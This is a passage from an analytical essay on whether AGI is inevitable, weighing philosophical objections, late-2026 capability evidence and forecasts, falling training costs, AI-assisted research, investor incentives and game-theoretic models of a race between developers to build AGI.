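The last answer is the weakest, because people cannot predict the open world either. A perfect simulation of a skilled engineer would do engineering as well as the engineer, which is all that AGI requires. The point about measurement is a good argument against copying a particular brain atom by atom, but AI developers instead use training to find some system that works.

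*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a blog post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly replies that people often build things without understanding how they work. A commenter objected that this misses the point, because Landgrebe and Smith believe the limits would hold however much anyone understood. That is a fair reading, but Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. A finite physical system can therefore cope with a non-ergodic world, so they need to explain why no machine could share whatever allows the brain to do so. Their best answer is that nobody could ever collect suitable training data for practical intelligence, the skill that works below the level of consciousness.

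### Whether the term means anything

Bender's main objection is that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. The term began as a label that helped sell a 1956 summer project to a funder, and people now apply it to chess programs, protein models, face matching and chatbots. In Bender's view, these are separate systems built for separate purposes, and grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Defining AI by its likeness to human intelligence does not help, because human intelligence is itself badly defined.

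*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formally defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the weight given to each task, a scoring method and a resource budget. It concludes that a small change in the tasks can change whether a system qualifies as AGI, and that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a system qualifies.

These are good objections to claims that AGI is inevitable, or already here, when the people making them don't define it. They do not show that a system that does nearly all cognitive work is impossible to build. A vague term can have clear cases, and a government worried about such a system could ban one without a test that works for every program. Describing AI as a collection of separate tools is also less accurate in 2026 than it once was, because one general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

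### What the AI of late 2026 can and cannot do

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge on their own. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he acknowledged that by August 2026 they could solve important open problems in mathematics, and that his doubt was no longer tenable.

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) updates a traditional argument from computability and complexity theory that finding proofs is inherently difficult. AI models' successes in mathematics do not refute this argument, because a general problem can be intractable even when many important cases are not. But it is now hard to argue that this difficulty prevents machines from solving the open problems that mathematicians care about.

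Solving open problems also answers the common doubt that AI models score well on tests only because they have already seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. Among 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws, and models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leaked answers inflate scores, though some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would have lowered them. Leaks can't explain how a model solves an open problem, because there was no earlier solution. The doubt also doesn't apply to much of the practical work that AI agents do, which now often includes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

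Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open world. They predict that models will fail on constantly renewed tests whose data did not exist during training. Forecasting tournaments come close to such a test, because the answers depend on events that have not happened yet. According to de Neufville, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, on 20 August 2026, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville, who works with a company that makes such agents, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The questions cover only part of life, but they include politics and economics, which are the kind of non-ergodic systems in which Landgrebe and Smith expect models to fail.

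Current systems still have serious weaknesses. *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that they train on vastly more data than any person encounters and fail in ways that people do not. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI is very effective at programming when people review its output carefully, but they blame unreviewed AI code for outages and higher maintenance costs. AI companies also still employ human researchers, which they would have little reason to do if their models could do all of the research equally well.

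This evidence undermines the prediction that van Rooij and colleagues drew from the Ingenia Theorem, that performance could not scale up to situations of human complexity. It does not refute the theorem itself, which is a result about arbitrary distributions. The evidence counts more directly against Landgrebe and Smith, who made a prediction about new situations that the results so far have gone against. It has little bearing on Lucas's argument, or on Bender's complaint that people use the term without defining it. Nobody has shown that AGI is possible by building it, at least under a strict definition, but the case for impossibility is now weak.

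### What forecasters expect

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. This forecast is now mainly of historical interest. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were off by only a little.

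Forecasts from late 2026 put AGI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than qualify as AGI.

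They extrapolated several trends, including the quality of AI's research judgement and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which they used to calculate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

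Since the forecast changed so much in three months, it could change again. The group has also erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was only about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But others also expect AGI soon. In November, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

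None of these headline figures includes a probability that AGI will never come. Grace and colleagues asked for the chance of AGI by certain years, or for the years by which that chance would reach certain levels. They then fitted each person's answers to a curve that eventually rises to 100%, so AGI's eventual arrival was built into their method. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI would never come could still have named a year by which the chance of AGI would reach 50%.

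The forecasts also leave out much of what governments might do. Lifland and colleagues state that their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they evidently do not consider the outcome they forecast inevitable.

If they are roughly right, there is very little time to build brakes. A 50% chance of AGI between November 2026 and the end of 2027 corresponds to a steady hazard of about 60% a year, three times the level at which gradual improvement would come too late. Laws, inspectorates and treaties usually take years, so the first brakes would have to be usable almost at once, such as a government order or an agreement among companies.

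Short forecasts make it clearer who would have to agree not to build AGI. If it is a year or two away, the people who could build it first mostly work at a few well-known companies, under governments that already have power over them. If it is thirty years away, some of the decisive companies may not exist yet. A government with thirty years to prepare could build much better institutions, but it might have to control far more people. Lifland and colleagues warn that even on a short timeline the number of possible builders could grow quickly, because China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

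## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The third premise of the argument for inevitability is that the cost of a given capability will keep falling until many could afford to build AGI. Like theft, falling costs would increase the number of possible builders. If training AGI costs a hundred billion dollars, only a few companies and governments can try, and everyone knows who they are. A small firm could do it without anyone noticing if the cost fell to a million.

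Two trends lower the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation, and methods improve, so developers need less of it. If a dollar buys *h* times as much computation each year and developers need 1/*a* as much, the cost falls by a factor of *a* × *h* a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

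### More computation for a dollar

*Chip performance per dollar*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. It covers 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

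Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters of data with one large jump are a weak basis for predicting the next twenty years. The figures also use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which can differ a lot from the speeds buyers get. And because the price includes NVIDIA's high profit margin, a price cut would raise performance per dollar without any progress in engineering. A shortage or government restrictions on sales could lower it.

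### Less computation for the same result

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance with current methods. One way to measure it is to retrain an old model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

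*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a well-known 2024 paper from Epoch AI, compared 231 models of different ages and sizes and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold improvement each year. The estimate covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the later training that teaches models to reason through problems.

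Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they vary enormously. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, collected them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, looked for the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one way of combining the results gives 60-fold a year and another gives 16-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

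The range is so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would mean a 240-million-fold improvement. Ho's earlier work also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made progress look as much as nine times faster than it was.

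It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better algorithms. Ho thinks better data may account for most of it. Developers now filter their training text much more carefully, pay for specialised material and train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Training on a larger model's outputs can save a great deal of compute, but only after somebody has trained the larger model, so the first builder of AGI could not use this method to copy an existing AGI.

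The cost of running a model falls too, which matters because an AGI that nobody could afford to run would not replace much human labour. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut this cost about threefold a year.

### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose that training a model with some capability costs $1 billion today. At constant rates of improvement, the time until it costs $1 million is

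ln(1,000) / ln(*a* × *h*) years.

If efficiency improves threefold a year and hardware value 1.4-fold, both close to the older estimates, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and reaches $1 million in about 4.8 years. If hardware value stops improving and efficiency improves only 1.2-fold a year, it takes about 38 years. Nobody has estimated that efficiency is improving that slowly now. The slower case assumes that governments have frozen hardware progress and that research on algorithms has nearly stopped.

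The table puts current estimates into the same formula.

| What the scenario assumes | Efficiency, per year | Hardware value, per year | Years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess, with chips improving as they have since 2023 | 10× | 1.49× | 2.6 |
| High end of Ho's range, same chips | 50× | 1.49× | 1.6 |
| Low end of Ho's range, same chips | 2× | 1.49× | 6.3 |
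| Ho's best guess, with hardware value frozen | 10× | 1× | 3.0 |
| Low end of Ho's range, with hardware value frozen | 2× | 1× | 10 |
| Hardware value frozen and research on algorithms severely restricted | 1.2× | 1× | 38 |

Freezing hardware makes little difference if algorithms improve quickly. On Ho's best guess, a freeze adds a delay of about five months. At the low end of the range, it adds more than three and a half years, which is still far from an indefinite delay. Governments would also have to slow algorithmic progress to keep a capability expensive for decades.

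The dollar figures cover only the compute for a final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Nobody knows what AGI would cost to train today, but the faster costs fall, the less this matters. If the starting cost were ten times higher, the cost would take ten months longer to fall to $1 million on Ho's best guess, and nearly thirteen years longer in the slowest scenario.

A bigger problem is that most of these rates measure how quickly developers match a capability someone has already demonstrated. Later developers know it can be reached, and often know roughly how the first developer reached it, so the rates may not apply to a capability no one has reached. They are better evidence about how quickly AGI would spread after its invention than about when someone will invent it.

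### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of training becoming cheaper through better efficiency. The first is an access effect: more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, because it requires less investment. The second is a performance effect: the same investment produces higher performance, so those who already spend the most can do things that no one could do before.

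They illustrate both with three groups: companies that spend heavily to lead the field, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the leaders become able to train one, then the firms with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals and academics, but by then the leaders have better models.

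If nothing restrains the leaders, the performance effect is likely to produce the first AGI, because it lets them reach new levels of capability without spending more. They are also spending much more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The access effect comes later and determines how many others can follow.

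If governments do restrain the leaders, the access effect becomes the main threat. Each year more people could afford to do what only the leaders can do now, and a ban would have to bind all of them. If a limit on compute counted operations instead of dollars, cheaper chips would not bring AGI within the limit, but better algorithms could. Suppose that AGI takes 10,000 times as much compute as the law allows. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a legal training run could produce AGI after four years. At twofold a year it would take about thirteen years, and at 1.2-fold about fifty. A fixed limit would therefore eventually stop preventing AGI, even if it were never repealed, unless regulators kept lowering it or algorithms stopped improving.

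Pilz and colleagues note that smaller developers can catch up with larger ones when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them. Such a ceiling would prevent AGI only if it were below the level of skilled people.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations treat efficiency as improving independently of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the dataset behind the eight-month estimate, which implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

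First, they took a small modern model, undid improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same standard. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a kind of network common before 2017.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally, 88% of it came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount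 of training data.

Small models gained much less. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, if hardware value stayed fixed, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take 23 years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from regulation or from shortages of energy or chips, could substantially slow progress in algorithms. Their result also suggests that the cost of a given capability may fall more slowly as the capability gets cheaper, because each new method would apply to a training run that earlier methods had already shrunk.

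But the evidence at large scale is thin. Their LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their conclusions about 2023 rely on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. They used other people's estimates for some kinds of progress, including better data, and did not cover anything after 2023. Ho thinks dependence on scale matters but cannot be the whole explanation, because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

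The finding gives a reason to expect slower progress under a ban as long as training runs stay small. That reason no longer holds if someone breaks the ban, because a large illegal run would get the full benefit of every method that works best at scale.

### Whether research could continue on limited compute

Inventing new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI (2025), estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced 36 innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If governments had limited researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight NVIDIA H100 chips, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. A quarter of them needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing exactly the same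 mathematics.

This and the findings about scale can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The Transformer was the invention that later gained most from scale, but the experiments in the original paper used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Such an invention can be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method may look unremarkable in small experiments, and a researcher who could run only small ones might discard it.

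Barnett's count probably understates how much compute research needs. It omits failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it counts a minor adjustment the same as the Transformer. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap on compute that would have had little effect in 2018 could have a much larger one now. A strict cap would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress considerably, but nothing in this evidence suggests that it would stop it.

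### Whether good ideas are running out

Progress might slow even without a cap. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept pace only by spending vastly more on research.

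Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Diminishing returns are a much weaker objection to AGI, which may need far fewer further discoveries. The chip industry also shows that a trend can continue for decades despite diminishing returns if people keep adding money and researchers. A world trying to prevent AGI would presumably reduce both each year, and diminishing returns would then help it. As the problems also get harder, a rate as low as 1.2-fold becomes easier to imagine.

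### AI as a researcher

The supply of researchers no longer depends only on people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight new problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested described each experiment to a second model, which wrote all the code, ran it and reported the results. The second model was the same in every trial. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip and take up to 120 hours in total.

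Twenty-four human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked under the same limits with the same coding assistant. At least two attempted each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation a model and the best expert attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert attempt used 40 hours of computation and the model used 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

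Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Growth in the quality of their final results has not sped up in the same way, and quality doubles about every 15 months. The multiplier is more worrying than final quality for a cap on compute, because a researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets as far as the expert in less than half the computing time.

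The problems suited AI in some respects, because each came with a clear score and quick feedback, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although with so few problems this could be chance. They also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions for originality, and it found none with a genuinely new component. But the experts' submissions had none either, so the result may reflect the problems and the time limit more than a weakness of AI.

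Better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which then do better research. Whether this feedback can make up for diminishing returns depends on its strength. Cunningham and colleagues test this by adding two percentages. The first is how much the yearly gain in efficiency changes when efficiency is 1% higher, leaving out any help from AI. It is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find. The second is the further change that comes from AI's help. If the sum is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, as the cost table assumes. If it is below 1, growth gradually fades unless people keep adding resources.

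By their rough calculation, the sum passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it is rising. The calculation left out the skill that TasteVal measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn added it, progress became self-sustaining under most of the plausible assumptions if AI ran the entire laboratory, but only under the more favourable ones if a third of research spending still went to people. Phil Trammell argues, in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of coordinating millions of virtual researchers could limit the progress of even a fully automated laboratory.

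A ban on frontier training would weaken this feedback, because the three-month doubling came from a succession of new frontier models. Existing models would remain as good at research as they are now, and their users could still give them longer to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no improvement.

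## Economic rewards and the number of capable actors

Falling costs let more people try to build AGI, but those people also need a reason to try. The fourth premise of the argument for inevitability is that the rewards are so large, and the capable actors so numerous, that someone will always try.

### What investors expect AI to earn

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The previous record was about $75 billion, raised in June by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

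Most of that value depends on money Anthropic has not yet earned. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that pace it would take in about $68 billion a year, and investors valued it at roughly 26 times that amount. It made an operating loss that quarter, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice and high prices. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all still losing money.

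Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined forecast for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Some of that will pay for warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI.

Companies also describe an enormous market to investors. A company's total addressable market is the revenue it would have if it won every possible sale. In August, Nolan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would put its own at more than $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output (*Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Anthropic was reportedly counting all the work that AI models could do. SpaceX had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion. The analyst Fred Hickey called Anthropic's figure absurd, since the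 entire US economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year.

The number is useless as a sales forecast, but it shows what attracts investors to AGI. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work would compete for a large share of the world's wages. Even 1% of $30 trillion is $300 billion a year, more than the nearly $200 billion in annual sales that Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade.

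### Profit, military advantage and sunk investment

Anthropic now earns its revenue from models that fall short of a strict definition of AGI, and it could keep selling them. Profit is a reason to build AGI only if better models would earn more than existing ones. That is likely, because competition quickly lowers the value of older models. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

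If AGI came to seem unprofitable, perhaps because rivals could copy each new model and sell it cheaply, private investors would stop funding it. Danger would discourage them much less, because a company keeps the revenue from a risky product while other people bear most of the harm. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that emerging technologies develop where there is money to be made, but that regulation helps determine where that is. If governments made companies pay for the damage their models did, for example, danger would reduce expected profit. This would work less well for the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

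The law also does not require every company to put profit first. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force it to build something the founders thought too dangerous. But Karpf points out that Amodei's worries did not stop the company from going public.

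Governments buy weapons that earn no revenue, so they might still want AGI for military use after investors had given up on it. They would then have to fund it themselves, and replacing the capital spending of the four technology companies would cost more than $700 billion a year. A government may want a system because it threatens an enemy, but a system that its owner cannot control is a poor weapon. The military motive would therefore weaken if generals came to expect a loss of control, though probably not if they thought only their rivals would be careless enough to lose control.

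Sunk investment is money a company has spent or promised and cannot get back. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion by early November. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined $630 billion of contracts in an earlier version of the prospectus and found that 70% of them by value could not be cancelled. Anthropic has to pay for that capacity even if it goes unused, so cancelling a training run would save very little.

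These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, but not to train AGI on them. It could use them to run existing models for customers. If AGI came to seem unprofitable, developers would sign fewer new contracts, but the old ones would keep machines available for years. Even if a developer went bankrupt, somebody might buy its chips cheaply. If a government wanted to ban AGI because it was dangerous, the companies and their lenders would have reason to lobby against the ban, since they would have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

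### How many developers are near the frontier

The number of capable developers depends on how far a company can trail the leaders and still count as capable. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. SpaceX and Meta have the money to compete with them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that its lead could be short-lived. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind. Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so those models are some months behind too.

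That makes roughly ten companies, all in the United States or China. Those two governments therefore have legal power over nearly everyone who could build AGI soon.

Chinese developers used to lag further behind. They took about a year or more to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, only about four months after OpenAI showed its first model of that kind. Chinese developers have not closed the gap since. These comparisons are rough, because a model can match another on some tasks but not others, and a company may withhold its best model for months.

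Followers also get some help from the leaders, partly through distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their Chinese rivals would lose this help and might slow down. But the Chinese companies lag by only some months, so the United States still could not pause alone for very long without giving up its lead.

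### The chance that everyone refrains

If ten companies each have a 90% chance of refraining from building AGI over some period, and each decides independently, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With three companies it would be 73%, and with twenty, 12%. For a 90% chance that all ten refrain, each would need about a 99% chance of refraining. If the period is one year and each company's chance stays at 90%, the chance that all ten refrain for ten years is about 1 in 38,000.

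People who think AGI inevitable give great weight to the number of actors, but independence among those actors is a poor assumption. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX. Axios expected most large investors to buy shares across the whole industry, so a change of mood on Wall Street could affect every developer. The American companies are subject to the same federal laws, and an alarming accident at one of them would frighten the others.

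Connections like these can greatly change the chance that all ten companies refrain. Suppose there is an 80% chance of conditions that favour restraint, such as a strict law or a recent scare. Each company is 99% likely to refrain under those conditions and 54% likely to otherwise. Each company's overall chance of refraining is still 90%, but the chance that all ten refrain is 72%, compared with 35% if they decided independently. If the companies always made the same choice, the chance that all ten refrain would be 90%.

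Connections between the companies' decisions can also make it less likely that all of them refrain. When one company stops, its customers and researchers become available to the others, which gives them a stronger reason to continue. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten always goes ahead, and each is equally likely to do so. Each company still refrains 90% of the time, but the chance that all of them refrain is zero. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of actors until we know whether restraint by one makes restraint by the others more likely. A law that binds everyone makes it more likely, while a voluntary pause by one company could easily make it less likely.

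### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has two simple models of such a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AGI no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built it. Promises to hold back do little to prevent building, because each side gains by breaking them. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and builds only if it expects the other to build, so the two sides mainly need to convince each other that they will keep their promises.

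People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that description for a nuclear arms race but rejects it for AI. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers described earlier, had made a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She imagines two players with ten units of wealth each. Building AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, and if both build, neither takes anything. She then adds the possibility that building AI destroys everything both players own, whoever builds it. The table shows what one player, A, gains or loses.

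| Who builds | No danger | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

If building carries no risk of destruction, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building in either case, since it gets 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and loses 1 instead of 10 if the rival builds. If destruction is certain, A should never build, even if the rival does. At a 50% chance of destruction, A should do whatever the rival does, so the race is an assurance game.

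The same calculation works for any probability of destruction, *p*. If the rival holds back, A's expected payoff from building is 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, A's expected payoff from building is −1 − 10*p*, which is better than losing 10 as long as *p* is below 90%. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45% and an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%. Few people think the danger from AGI is as high as 45%, but Grace acknowledges that the payoffs are made up and that human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If each player loses 100 units from destruction instead of ten, the assurance game begins when *p* is only about 8%.

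Grace also tried a more complicated model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AGI that does not share human values has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the value of a player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because its safety work can make the winner's AI safer. Grace calls these models flawed and says the results depend heavily on the numbers used. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that companies are visibly racing but argues that going fast is not clearly in even their selfish interest.

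This is a good argument against assuming that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show that the race is an assurance game. The simple games leave out the benefits AGI might bring everyone, such as cures for diseases, which would make building it more attractive. Players also act on their own estimates of the danger. If one company's directors put the danger at 2% while everyone else puts it at 20%, that company may build, and its rivals then have a reason to build too. Grace thinks good information could solve much of the problem, just as nobody needs a treaty to stop people eating sand. But everyone already agrees that eating sand is a bad idea, and the leading developers are not close to that kind of agreement about AGI.

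Companies' statements do not settle whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company in an assurance game would say this, but so could one in a prisoner's dilemma, since it would gain if its rivals believed it and stopped.

### How suspicion can restart a race

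Even if both sides would rather hold back, each may worry that the other has a secret project. In the game with a 50% chance of destruction, let *q* be the probability that the rival is secretly building. A's expected loss is 10*q* if it holds back and 1 + 5*q* if it builds, so building is better when *q* is above 20%. The rival can do the same calculation, so each may start building because it suspects the other, making both suspicions correct.

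*Why AGI is not like climate change* explains why suspicion would be a particular problem with AGI. A rival's lead in AI is largely invisible, unlike the collapse of a fishery. Countries can also cut their emissions in small steps over decades, which gives them time to notice cheating and respond. In the most pessimistic accounts of AGI, they would have no later chance to respond, because whoever builds it first keeps the advantage.

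The level of suspicion that would justify building depends on how bad each side thinks the outcome could be. If destruction means a loss of 100 units and its probability is 50%, A should hold back unless it is at least 92% sure that the rival is building. If the probability is 10%, the threshold falls to 20%. Fear of a secret project can thus prevent cooperation in an assurance game, but this is much less likely when both sides greatly fear AGI itself. Inspections could also help by lowering *q*.

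### How much the rewards explain

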